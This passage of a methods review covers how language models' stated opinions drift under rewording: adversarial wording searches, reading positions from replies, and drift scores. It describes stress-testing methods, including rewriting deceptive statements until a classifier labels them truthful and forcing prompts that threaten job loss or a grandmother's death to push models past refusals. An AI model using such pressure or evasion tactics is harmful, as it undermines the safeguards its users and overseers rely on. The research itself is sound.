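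The same paraphrase was the worst for all three Llama models on only 2% of requests, and almost never the worst for all seven models. A bad wording found on one model is therefore a poor test of another. Cao and colleagues also could not predict a model's worst wording from the model itself. The probability a model assigned to a prompt did not help, since improbable prompts did better on some requests and worse on others. A small network trained on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-chat did about as well as chance at picking the better of two paraphrases. When shown the best and worst wordings and asked which would lead to the more helpful reply, the most successful model chose correctly 58.92% of the time.

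The worst template also changes from one question to the next. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that a single template was rarely the best or the worst across all examples. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between template and example, meaning that a template helped on some examples and hurt on others. Searching for the worst wording of each question should therefore find much more drift than searching for one bad template for a whole questionnaire.

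### Searching formats on a fixed budget

Running every candidate takes a lot of compute when there are hundreds of them. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) applied an early solution, FormatSpread, to the layout of templates. They wrote by hand a grammar of equivalent formats that varies the separators after field names such as "Passage" and "Answer", the spacing between fields, capitalization and how options are numbered. The field names and the question stay the same, so there is little doubt that the meaning does too. Even so, in a stereotype classification task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The scoring compared only the probabilities of the valid answers, so replies in the wrong form can't explain the difference.

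Sclar and colleagues define *spread* as the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. With 320 formats and 1,000 questions, testing everything takes 320,000 evaluations per task. Their method, FormatSpread, treats the choice of which format to run next as a bandit problem, like a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It uses Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over each format's accuracy. At each step, the program draws a random value from every distribution, runs the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution with the results. Formats that do well get more runs, but formats with few runs still get some because their distributions are wide. The program uses half of its evaluations to find the best format and the other half to find the worst, for which it runs the format with the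 lowest draw.

With 51,200 evaluations, 16% of the number needed for a full evaluation, this method came within one point of the true spread. Dividing the same number of evaluations equally among the formats came within four points. FormatSpread doesn't need access to the model's weights, and Sclar and colleagues ran it on GPT-3.5 for less than $10 per task. The median spread over 53 tasks was 6.4 points, and the largest was 56.2.

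A search might take less computation if it started from one format, made a small change, kept it if it helped, and repeated. Sclar and colleagues tested whether this could work by taking chains of three formats, each one change away from the last, and counting how often accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both steps. This happened in 32% to 34% of chains, and random ordering would give 33%. A format's accuracy is therefore little help in predicting the effect of a further change. Rewordings of an opinion item may be easier to search, because a loaded word such as "outlaw" could shift the answer in the same direction in every wording that contains it.

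### Rewriting after seeing the answer

Both methods so far choose from a fixed list. A language model can instead write a candidate wording, see how the target model responds and write another. This also works without the target's weights. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), people and a language model, Llama 3.3, rewrote statements that a small classifier had labelled as truthful or deceptive. They had up to ten attempts to change the label while keeping the meaning, and after each attempt they saw the classifier's label and confidence. The classifier's initial confidence was at least 80% for every statement, which excluded borderline cases where the label would change too easily. The same precaution would make sense when testing whether rewording changes a language model's stated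 positions.

Llama 3.3 made 90.6% of the deceptive statements pass as truthful but only 4.2% of the truthful ones pass as deceptive. People succeeded about 52% of the time in both directions. A researcher who relied on the language model alone would have concluded that the label "truthful" was almost impossible to change, when people could change it about half the time. People may have succeeded partly because they rewrote more loosely. Independent raters found that the human versions fitted a summary of the original story less well, and the researchers dropped the 70 worst before computing these figures. Still, a rewriting model might be just as lopsided with opinions, for example by finding wordings that attract agreement far more easily than ones that attract disagreement. A failed search may therefore be due to the rewriter.

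Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, use a similar loop on chat models. They study whether a model can predict its own behaviour, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer, and they want to train models on edits with surprising effects. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5 by default, breaks the prompt into elements such as facts, constraints and unstated assumptions. It then proposes edits to parts of the prompt where the first model's answer is likely to be uncertain, such as an ambiguous phrase. The edits are meant either to look harmless but change the answer, or to look important but have no effect on it. The pipeline runs the first model several times on the original and edited prompts, and sends failed edits back for revision. By default, an edit meant to flip the answer must do so in at least 60% of runs, so that a single chance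 flip doesn't count.

In one example, Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem whose answer is 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine runs out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When asked separately, both models said the edit would not change their answer, so asking them could not replace running the variant, as in the older experiments by Cao and colleagues.

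These edits must look innocuous, but they are not paraphrases, because they may add an instruction or change the content of the problem. In an opinion item, such an edit could add a reason to support or oppose the policy, and a change of answer would then measure persuasion. A researcher could adapt the pipeline by asking for edits that keep the original meaning and rejecting any that don't before they reach the target model.

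### Changing the hidden state instead of the words

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, avoid writing paraphrases altogether. Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, adds a vector δ to the model's hidden states partway through the layers and treats the result as a "continuous paraphrase" of the request. It requires the weights, because the program has to insert δ and calculate how each small change to it affects the output. The inner loop solves

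maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the vector and J is the model's loss on a reference reply, which is low when the model considers that reply likely. The program alternates between adjusting δ and adjusting a penalty, which grows whenever δ breaks the constraint. An outer loop then holds δ fixed and trains the model to produce the reference reply in spite of it. The aim is to make the model more robust, and the search is a means to that end.

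The method relies on an observation about Llama-2-13b-chat. On the RobustAlpacaEval requests, the hidden states for the worst paraphrase were further from those for the original than the hidden states for two paraphrases of the same request typically were from each other. This comparison is uneven because GPT-4 drafted the paraphrases but not the originals, so any paraphrase may be closer to another paraphrase than to the original. Fu and Barez also report a modest correlation of 0.36, across requests, between the distance to the worst paraphrase and the loss of quality. This doesn't show that the most distant paraphrase of a given request is the worst one.

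Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method raised the worst-case score from 1.44 to 1.99 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.01 to 1.59 for Mistral-7B. The best-case scores were 49.79 and 41.93, so most of the gap between the worst and best cases remained.

The inner loop is unsuitable for finding drift because its constraint keeps the probability of the reference reply nearly the same. If that reply is the model's original position, the constraint tends to exclude any δ that would flip it. A researcher could instead limit the length of δ and search for the largest change in the answer, which is close to the older method of latent adversarial training. But a short δ doesn't guarantee the same meaning, and there may be no sentence that produces the altered state. The search would show that the position is fragile somewhere nearby in the model's internal space, without producing a wording that a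 person could read and check.

### More tries find more flips

Suppose each variant flips an item's answer with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k variants flips it is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

With 10 variants this is 40%, and with 50 it is 92%, even though the model is equally stable in both cases. A finding that "92% of positions flipped under adversarial rewording" therefore mostly reflects k, the number of variants tried.

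Cao and colleagues' data show the same effect. They calculated what Llama-2-70B-chat would have scored with fewer wordings per request, averaging over every possible selection from the eleven:

| Wordings tried | Worst | Best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | 29.18 | 0 |
| 2 | 21.01 | 37.34 | 16.33 |
| 5 | 13.95 | 47.55 | 33.60 |
| 11 | 9.38 | 54.86 | 45.48 |

They justify stopping at ten paraphrases by arguing that the scores level off, but the eleventh wording still added 1.3 points to the gap between the best and worst scores. The gap is also about as large as ordinary scatter in the scores would produce. The range of eleven draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.2 standard deviations, and the average standard deviation within a request was 15.61, which gives a gap of about 50. The gap therefore adds little for a reader who already knows k and the standard deviation. Sclar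 and colleagues similarly estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least five points in about 17% of tasks.

Researchers should therefore report a worst-case figure with the number of wordings they searched (k) and their budget, meaning the number of times they ran the model. For example, FormatSpread's results for GPT-3.5 come from 320 formats and 40,000 evaluations. If the search used a rewriter, they should also name it.

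Some items are more fragile than others, and comparing results for several values of k can show this. Suppose a tenth of the items flip in half of their wordings and the rest never flip. The average flip probability is again 0.05, but about 10% of items now show at least one flip, whether k is 10 or 50. If that share keeps rising with k, many items are probably slightly fragile, but if it levels off early, most of the flips probably come from a few very fragile items.

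Selection also exaggerates the effect of chance. If wording had no effect and the 5% came entirely from random sampling of the model's replies, a search over 10 variants would still find a "flip" in 40% of items. The researcher should run each selected wording again and report only the new answers.

Paraphrasing mistakes are another problem, because a variant that changes the meaning is especially likely to change the answer. If 2% of candidates alter the meaning, a set of 50 contains at least one of them 64% of the time, and the search will tend to pick it. Checking a random sample of the variants would therefore underestimate how often the selected wordings have changed the meaning. A person should read every selected wording against its original, which takes only one comparison per item.

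### Typical users and determined searchers

A random sample of wordings estimates how often rewording changes the answer, while a search looks for the largest change rewording can cause. If a researcher draws 50 wordings at random from the ways people ask a question and three of them flip the answer, then about 6% of users would get the other answer. Drawing more wordings makes this estimate more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. In Cao and colleagues' data, the average score stays at 29.18 however many wordings they include, while the worst score keeps falling. Finding no flips in 50 random wordings suggests that the true rate is below about 6%. These estimates depend on the wordings resembling what people actually write, which is doubtful for fifty paraphrases by a single language model.

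A search tests whether any equivalent wording changes the answer. One confirmed example is enough to show that the question's meaning alone doesn't determine the model's position. This matters when somebody has a reason to look for such a wording, such as a campaigner who wants to quote a chatbot in support of a policy. But one example doesn't show how often the problem occurs. If each wording flips the answer with probability 0.01, a search through 500 independent wordings will almost certainly find a flip, even though 99% of users would never see one. A failed search doesn't set a limit on the flip rate either, because its candidates are not a random sample.

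FormatSpread searches for extremes, but only among formats that a "non-adversarial user" might plausibly choose, so its result is closer to the worst result an ordinary user could get by chance.

### From accuracy to positions

Most of these methods were built to measure accuracy or the quality of replies, where a lower score is worse. With a stated position, neither end of the scale is worse, so the researcher has to search for both the wording that draws the most agreement and the wording that draws the least. FormatSpread's divided budget already suits this, and Sclar and colleagues note that other measures, such as the length or toxicity of a reply, could replace accuracy.

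To find drift on a questionnaire, the researcher should count the items on which the model gives the same answer as it did in the original format, and search for the format with the lowest count. Counting "agree" where FormatSpread counts a correct answer would instead find the formats with the highest and lowest share of agreement. That search can miss drift, because a format that turns 20 agreements into disagreements and 20 disagreements into agreements leaves the share unchanged.

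A search also works better if it can detect wordings that almost change the answer. When the program receives only "agree" or "disagree", a wording that lowers the probability of "agree" from 0.95 to 0.55 looks the same as one that has no effect. Pfründer and colleagues' rewriters could build on partial success because they saw the classifier's confidence. Some chat services don't reveal their models' probabilities, so researchers have to estimate them from repeated runs. Testing 100 items with 50 wordings each, and running each wording 20 times, takes 100,000 calls to the model.

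## Reading a position out of the model's reply

A call to a model returns text or a set of probabilities, which the researcher has to turn into a label such as "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". Suppose a model answers "The city should ban cars in the centre" with "A. Agree" and, after the prompt is reworded, with "Yes, a ban would make the centre safer." A person would record the same position twice. A program that searches for "agree" finds nothing in the second reply, and if the researcher counts unmatched replies as neutral, the model appears to have drifted. The same program would misread "I agree that traffic is a problem, but a ban goes too far" as support for the ban.

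Researchers use four main methods, often in combination. With *forced choice*, the researcher instructs the model to pick one of the listed options. With *option probabilities*, the researcher ignores the written reply and compares how probable each option's letter is as the next token. *String matching* searches the reply for an option's letter or wording. People or an *LLM judge*, a language model used to classify replies, can also read free text and decide which position it expresses. The methods differ most in how they handle replies that don't take a side.

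| Method | Refusal | Neutral answer | Arguments for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Discouraged by the instruction | Possible only if the list has a neutral option | Pushed to one side |
| Option probabilities | Hidden, unless "refuse" is an option | Hidden, unless the list has a neutral option | Hidden |
| String matching | Usually no match | No match, unless the list has a neutral option | No match, or a match with an option the reply happens to mention |
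| Free text with a reader or judge | Own label, if the scheme has one | Own label, if the scheme has one | Own label, or merged with "neutral" |

### Option probabilities

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. The prompt lists the options and ends with "Answer:". The researcher takes the probability of each option's letter as the next token and rescales these probabilities to add up to one. With two options,

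p(agree) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Rescaling the probabilities of A ("agree") and B ("disagree") to sum to 1 discards everything else the model might have written. Suppose A has a probability of 0.02, B has 0.01, and "I" has 0.90 because the model is about to write "I can't take sides on this". The rescaled probability of "agree" is 0.67. If a rewording swaps the probabilities of A and B, it falls to 0.33, and the researcher records a flip although the model would have declined to answer both times.

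Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models 414 survey questions about public issues and compared each model's most probable option letter with the option it chose in its written reply. In the Llama 2 family, the two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained much of the disagreement, since the smallest model refused up to 51.4% of the questions in writing, but a considerable part had other causes.

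When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the probabilities favoured C about 85% of the time in the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32.1% under an instruction without the sample. The written answers were spread more evenly. A researcher who read only the probabilities would therefore have seen the model's position change on many questions when only the template had changed.

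Wang and colleagues also asked every question with the options in ten different orders. Written answers varied less than the probability-based ones in five of the six models. Part of this consistency may come from refusals, because a model that refuses in all ten orders counts as perfectly consistent. The smallest Llama 2 model, which refused most often, gained the most consistency, while one Mistral model that kept to the requested format gained almost none.

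Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the bias toward the letter A in 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau conducts every year. They asked each question with the options in many orders and calculated

A-bias = P(the model picks the option labelled A) − 1/k

where k is the number of options. A model that ignored the letters would score zero. Every model showed a substantial bias, and the strongest biases were in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Models trained to follow instructions were about as biased as the others.

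Averaging over all the orders removes the bias but may leave little else. Among base models, which have had no training in following instructions, the averaged answers were close to an even split on every question. To see why, suppose a model picks A with probability 0.9 whatever A stands for. "Agree" then gets 0.9 when it is option A and 0.1 when it is option B. A researcher who treats the order as a variant will find a flip on every item, and one who averages over both orders will get 0.5 on every item and find no drift, but neither result measures the model's position on the policies.

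An even split is a reasonable answer to the census questions, because they ask about facts such as the respondent's sex or health insurance, and a language model has neither. The instruction-trained models also varied more from question to question after averaging. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues extended their work to opinion surveys, but mainly to show that models seem to resemble whichever group of people gives the most evenly spread answers. When measuring drift, it is safer to present every wording in the same set of option orders, so that a tendency to choose A affects all wordings alike.

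### Replies that leave the format

Reading the written reply avoids the problem of hidden refusals, but a simple program may not find the answer in it. Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 replies by hand and tested several automatic methods on a held-out share of them. String matching found the right label 55% of the time. A language model with seven billion parameters did worse, at 35%, with no examples. It reached 72% with four examples in the prompt, 96% after training on 80 labelled replies, and 99% after training on 1,000. Today's much larger models would probably need less help, but they can still misread replies.

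String matching can favour some wordings rather than just blur the results, because rewording a prompt can change the format of the reply. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, studied prompts that ask for a bare label or a single letter. They wrote five variants of each of 150 queries and ran five compact models from 2025 at temperature zero. The variants often led the models to reply in conversational prose, which exact matching misjudged. Only about 22% of the replies to variants of these prompts contained the correct label anywhere, and Liu and Meng report that the other 78% or so fell entirely outside the set of allowed answers.

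These two shares account for all the replies, with none counted as naming a wrong option, so the second share probably includes some ordinary mistakes. Some variants also expanded the query, which may have made the request for a bare label less prominent. Even so, a template can affect whether the model gives a label as well as which one, as Liu and Chu's results on cues like "Answer:" already suggested. Liu and Meng found that the type of task predicted the loss of format better than the choice of model did.

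Replies that don't match the expected answer format affect a drift score differently depending on how the researcher handles them. Suppose a model supports a policy in all ten wordings of a question, but answers with a letter in seven and in prose in three. A human reader would put its consistency at 100%. If the researcher counts the unmatched replies as a separate category, consistency falls to 70%. Leaving them out brings it back to 100%, but it would also be 100% if the three prose replies had opposed the policy. Researchers should therefore report the share of unmatched replies for each wording. If that share differs a lot between wordings, they need to read the replies before drawing any conclusion about drift.

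### Forcing the model to choose

Telling the model to answer with only a label seems to solve both problems, since it leaves no prose to misread and no hidden refusal. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how this instruction affects the answers, using the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "The rich are too highly taxed". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The test then places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

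Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given this test to language models, ten of which had forced a choice. David Rozado, for example, repeated a prompt up to ten times until the model gave a valid answer and picked an answer at random if none came. In a drift study, these random picks would create false flips. If a model never answers an item, two random picks from the four options fall on opposite sides half the time.

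For their own experiments, in January 2024, Röttger and colleagues ran ten models at temperature zero: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, Zephyr, and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Companies have since replaced all of these with newer models. The prompts used five degrees of forcing:

1. The four options, with no instruction to choose.
2. An instruction to answer only with the label.
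3. An added statement that the model has to pick one of the four options.
4. The same, "or I will lose my job".
5. The same, with the added threat that the user's grandmother will die.

Without forcing, four of the ten models never gave a valid answer, and one version of GPT-3.5 gave only one. The Llama 2 models gave valid answers to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the propositions, and the two Mistral models to 75.8% and 71.0%. With forcing, one Mistral model gave a valid answer every time, and both versions of GPT-3.5 did so for at least 80.6% of the propositions. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned a lost job or a dying grandmother. Both GPT-4 models gave hardly any valid answers, however strong the pressure.

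These percentages measure how often a model picked an option, not whether it picked the same side under each instruction. They still matter because researchers can measure drift only in models that answer. Without enough valid answers, the GPT-4 models would have looked stable or dropped out of the study.

Röttger and colleagues then read 100 of the unforced replies that their program had marked as invalid, ten from each model. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, usually because it was an AI. Yet 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 gave arguments for one side, and only 6 were refusals to answer. A researcher who labelled all invalid replies as refusals would therefore have been wrong most of the time, and would have missed the roughly one fifth that supported one side.

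People also found refusals hard to recognise. The two annotators agreed in every case on whether the model had disclaimed an opinion, but disagreed in 18 cases on what else the reply did. In ten of those, only one annotator called the reply a refusal. A reply such as "I don't have opinions, but supporters say this and critics say that" can count as a refusal or as a two-sided answer, depending on the annotators' instructions. Rewording the question may therefore change a model's recorded position even when its replies say much the same thing.

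### Ten templates and an open-ended test

For the paraphrase test, Röttger and colleagues chose the two models that had given the most valid answers, Mistral 7B v0.1 and the later version of GPT-3.5. They changed only the opening question, keeping the same propositions, options and fourth degree of forcing. The ten versions of the question included "What is your opinion on the following proposition", "What is your view" and "How do you perceive". Mistral contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23, agreeing under at least one version and disagreeing under another. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

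Random sampling can hardly explain these contradictions at temperature zero, and misread replies can't explain many of them, because the models answered with labels. But more templates would probably have turned up more contradictions. The result also comes from two models that were selected because they readily answered when pressed.

The templates also moved the overall scores, although both models stayed on the libertarian left. Mistral's economic score, where lower numbers are further left, went from −3.6 when the prompt asked for its "perspective" to −6.0 when it asked how the model "perceives" the propositions. GPT-3.5's score was −1.5 with "perceive" and −3.2 with "state your opinion". "Perceive" isn't quite equivalent to the other wordings, so part of the movement in both models may come from asking a slightly different question. This objection doesn't apply to the example about sex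 outside marriage, because few readers would distinguish between someone's thoughts on a proposition and their view of it.

In a final experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the answer options and asked for free text. The prompts described ten occasions for giving an opinion, such as a debate, a podcast or a personal blog. They still told the model to take a clear stance, so the responses were less constrained but still partly forced. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposition.

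Mistral mostly agreed with 23 propositions in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in the open-ended one. GPT-3.5 did the same on 19 propositions, and neither model switched the other way on any. If the positions had just been unstable, some would have moved each way, so one of the formats probably pushes answers in a particular direction. The multiple-choice format may encourage agreement, or writing an opinion piece may encourage disagreement. Röttger and colleagues didn't vary the order of the options, so they can't rule out a preference for certain labels or places in the list.

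A researcher who used labels for some variants and free text for others would have recorded these differences as drift. They may be a real effect of the format, but they don't measure the effect of rewording. In the open-ended version, where the format was constant, Mistral still contradicted itself on 10 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 13. Both counts are lower than in the multiple-choice version, though Röttger and colleagues suspect that the models' general tendency to disagree in free text may account for the difference. Some of the remaining contradictions may also arise because the prompts set different occasions for writing, and a newspaper commentary calls for a different kind of text than a reply to a survey interviewer.

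### Is the sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how replies are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. They scored the replies with standard automatic methods and again with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the answer.

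On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the automatic method compared the likelihoods of the options. The accuracy of Gemma-2, an open model from Google, had a standard deviation across templates of 0.28 with this method and 0.005 with the judge. The judge also made the ranking of the four open models much more stable, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that two templates rank the models identically.

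The templates may explain why likelihoods did so badly. Some label the options with letters and others with numbers, and several require a fixed phrase, such as "I have chosen option", before the choice. A model that follows this instruction doesn't begin its reply with the option's label, so the label's likelihood at that point may be a poor guide to the answer, whereas a judge can read the whole sentence. The improvement also appears in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the standard deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018.

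A judge is not always necessary. For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies expressions and checks whether two of them are equivalent, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. The problem is therefore rigid matching, and a drift study with fixed options might only need a program that recognises all the usual ways of naming an option.

The argument is persuasive for average accuracy on questions with known answers, but it applies less well to stated positions. A judge given the correct answer only has to compare the reply with it, whereas a judge of opinions has to infer from the text whether the author supports the policy. Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, if the gains and losses cancel out. A change from one wrong option to another doesn't affect accuracy, but in an opinion survey it could be a change from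 "agree" to "disagree".

An average can hide how often the template changes whether an answer is right, as Hua and colleagues' own human check shows. Three students read the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. They judged the model right under every template or wrong under every template on 73% of the questions. This share was 88% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but only 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

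Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence that templates matter little. That is fair for ranking models, but the same figures suggest that templates do matter for drift on single items. GPQA Diamond may be the closest comparison for opinions, because the model was probably unsure of many answers. Röttger and colleagues' open-ended test provides more direct evidence, because a judge read the replies and the contradictions remained.

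### When the judge is unreliable too

Even a very accurate judge can make answers appear to drift. If it mislabels 1% of replies, independently of each other, about 10% of items with ten variants will have at least one wrong label. Röttger and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human ones on 100 open-ended replies from each model. The labels matched for 99% of Mistral's replies and 100% of GPT-3.5's. At a true error rate of 1%, about six of the 62 propositions would have at least one wrong label, and Mistral contradicted itself on ten. For GPT-3.5, finding no errors in 100 replies is still compatible with an error rate of about 3%. At that rate, about 16 propositions would have a wrong label, more than the 13 on which it contradicted itself. These estimates are pessimistic, because errors probably cluster in a few ambiguous texts, and mislabelling a reply as "neither" doesn't create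 a contradiction. Still, a check of 100 replies is too small to show that the contradictions are real.

The check also contained few difficult cases. The annotators labelled 158 of the 200 replies as "disagree", so a judge that always gave that answer would have been right 79% of the time. They labelled only ten as neither agreeing nor disagreeing. GPT-4 was instructed to say in a single word whether the text agreed or disagreed, so it also faced a forced choice. Its high accuracy might not carry over to texts from models that are free to weigh both sides.

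The choice of judge can also affect the measured sensitivity. Hua and colleagues scored Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers to ARC-Challenge with two judges. The standard deviation across templates was 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them and 0.020 when Gemini itself did. If both judges saw the same replies, most of the variation in the second figure must come from the judging. For the other six models, the two judges gave similar results. Agreement between judge and humans was close to perfect on most benchmarks, with a kappa of 0.92 overall, but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where models answer questions about stories in their own words. The human readers' agreement with each other was barely higher there, at 0.69. Free-text opinions probably resemble that task more than multiple-choice science questions.

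A judge is a language model with its own prompt, which can also be reworded. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how much rewording affects 25 judges on 880 items. In one pair of instructions, the judge decides under the first whether a statement is "factually correct" and under the second whether it is "accurate", answering yes or no to both. Each judge saw every item twice under each wording, so the researchers could compare how much its answers changed between wordings with how much they changed when the prompt was identical.

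Rewording the judge's instructions reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the effect exceeded the threshold Bellibatlu and colleagues had set for practical importance. The largest effect, about three times the next largest, was on rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and it remained the largest when they reduced the ratings to two categories. A judge that rates how strongly a text supports a policy may therefore be harder to reproduce than one that only decides whether it does. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic checks can't prove that two instructions ask for the same judgement, a common problem when testing rewordings.

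*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports larger effects from a much smaller test. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of responses to ten questions, with 20 runs under each of two prompts. The preferred response was the same under both prompts for eight questions with GPT-4o-mini and seven with GPT-4.1-mini. Seven matches out of ten are compatible with a true match rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the wording.

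These results mainly mean that two researchers could report different amounts of drift from the same replies. Within one study, the judge's instruction normally stays fixed while the replies vary, and neither test measured how that variation affects the judge's labels. The greater danger is that the judge gives different labels to two replies that express the same view in different words, such as "I would support a ban" and "A ban has much to recommend it". A judge that is sensitive to the wording of its instructions may well be sensitive to the wording of replies too, but testing this would require human-checked paraphrases of the replies.

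A person can check the judge by reading both replies behind each apparent flip, without knowing which wording produced them, to find false flips, and a random sample of pairs that the judge labelled alike, to find missed ones. The judge should classify every reply against the same statement, because a reply that agrees with "The city should not ban cars" disagrees with "The city should ban cars". Refusals, neutral answers and two-sided answers need separate labels, so that a change from "agree" to a refusal isn't counted as a change of side. Bellibatlu and colleagues also separate the judge's own refusals from output that their program can't read. This would matter for contentious items, because a judge may decline to classify some replies and leave data missing where positions are most likely to differ.

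## Scoring drift and separating it from chance

Once every reply has a label, the researcher has to summarise the labels in a score. Suppose a model answers "The city should ban cars in the centre" in five wordings, with ten runs of each at temperature 1, and every reply is either "agree" or "disagree":

| Wording | "Agree" | "Disagree" | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | Agree |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | Agree |
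| 3 | 9 | 1 | Agree |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | Disagree |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | Disagree |

The model's answers seem to favour the ban in three wordings and oppose it in two. But the answers also varied within every wording, so some of the difference between wordings may be due to chance.

### Scores based on one answer per wording

Consistency is the share of wordings that receive the most frequent answer. If V is the number of wordings and n(a) is the number whose majority answer is a, then

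consistency = max n(a) / V

which here gives 3/5, or 0.6. That is the lowest value possible with five wordings and two answers. A model that answered each wording at random would average about 0.69 with five wordings and 0.58 with 25, so consistency figures are comparable only between studies that use the same number of wordings. The score also ignores margins. It would still be 0.6 if the first three wordings had each drawn six agreements instead of eight or nine.

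The *flip rate* compares every other wording with a baseline:

flip rate = (wordings whose majority answer is on the other side from the baseline's) / (V − 1)

With wording 1 as the baseline, the majority answer flips for two of the other four wordings, a rate of 0.5. With wording 4 as the baseline, the rate is 0.75. A baseline makes sense if one wording has a special status, such as the published text of a questionnaire. Otherwise the researcher can compare all pairs of wordings. In the example, six of the ten pairs have opposite majority answers, a rate of 0.6.

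Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, also average over pairs. Their PromptSensiScore for one item is

S = Σ |Y(i) − Y(j)| / (number of pairs)

where Y(i) is the score of the reply to wording i and the sum runs over all pairs. The score for a whole test is the average of S over its items. Zhuo and colleagues set Y to 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, or use a quality rating between 0 and 1 from an LLM judge. For opinions, a researcher can set Y to 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree", which gives 0.6 again. Quality ratings would not work, because a good argument for the ban and an equally good argument against it would have the same rating and show no drift.

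Zhuo and colleagues generally call a model highly robust if its average score is below 0.1. If one of their 12 prompts gives a different result from the other 11, the item scores 11/66, or 0.17. A model can therefore average below 0.1 even if this happens on more than half of the items.

Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement between annotators, can also compare a reworded questionnaire with the original. Suppose a model agrees with 90 of 100 statements in each version and gives the same answer to 84 of them. Two unrelated sets of answers with the same agreement rates would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so

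κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

The model looked stable mostly because it agrees with nearly everything. If it agreed with every statement in both versions, kappa would be undefined. Kappa is also useless for a single item because separate runs are independent. Pairing the runs of wording 1 with the runs of wording 3 would give a kappa of about zero, although the model agreed with the statement nine times out of ten under both wordings.

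### Scores based on the distribution of answers

The *total variation distance* between two wordings compares their full answer distributions, p and q:

TVD = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

With only two answers, this measure is the difference between the shares of "agree". It is 0.5 for wordings 1 and 4, and averages 0.34 over all ten pairs. Unlike consistency, it accounts for margins. But it ignores the order of the options, so on a seven-point scale a move from 6 to 5 counts as much as a move from 6 to 1. It is also too high when there are few runs. If the true rate of "agree" is 66%, two batches of ten answers to the same wording would differ by about 0.17 on average.

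Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, pool the answers instead of comparing pairs. Their *sensitivity* is the entropy of the pooled answers, divided by its maximum:

S = −Σ p̄(a) ln p̄(a) / ln C

Here p̄(a) is the average probability of answer a across the wordings and C is the number of options. In the example, the average probability of "agree" is 0.66, which gives a sensitivity of 0.92. A score of 0 means the model always gave the same answer, and 1 means its answers were spread evenly across the options. The score also depends on C, so an even split between two answers scores 1 if there are two options but 0.36 on a seven-point scale.

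The sensitivity would also be 0.92 if the model agreed with probability 0.66 in every wording, so the score mixes the effect of wording with random variation between runs. Errica and colleagues largely avoid this by setting the temperature to zero. At higher temperatures, the researcher can subtract the average entropy of the answers to each wording from the sensitivity. In the example, that average is 0.70, which leaves 0.22 due to wording.

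In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) also estimate how much of a model's uncertainty comes from prompt sensitivity. They argue that the answer distribution for one prompt may not show how uncertain the model is about the question's meaning. Someone who ran wording 1 a thousand times might measure its 90% agreement precisely without learning that wording 5 gets about 30%. Cox and colleagues found that sampling across paraphrases made models' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, without reducing their accuracy.

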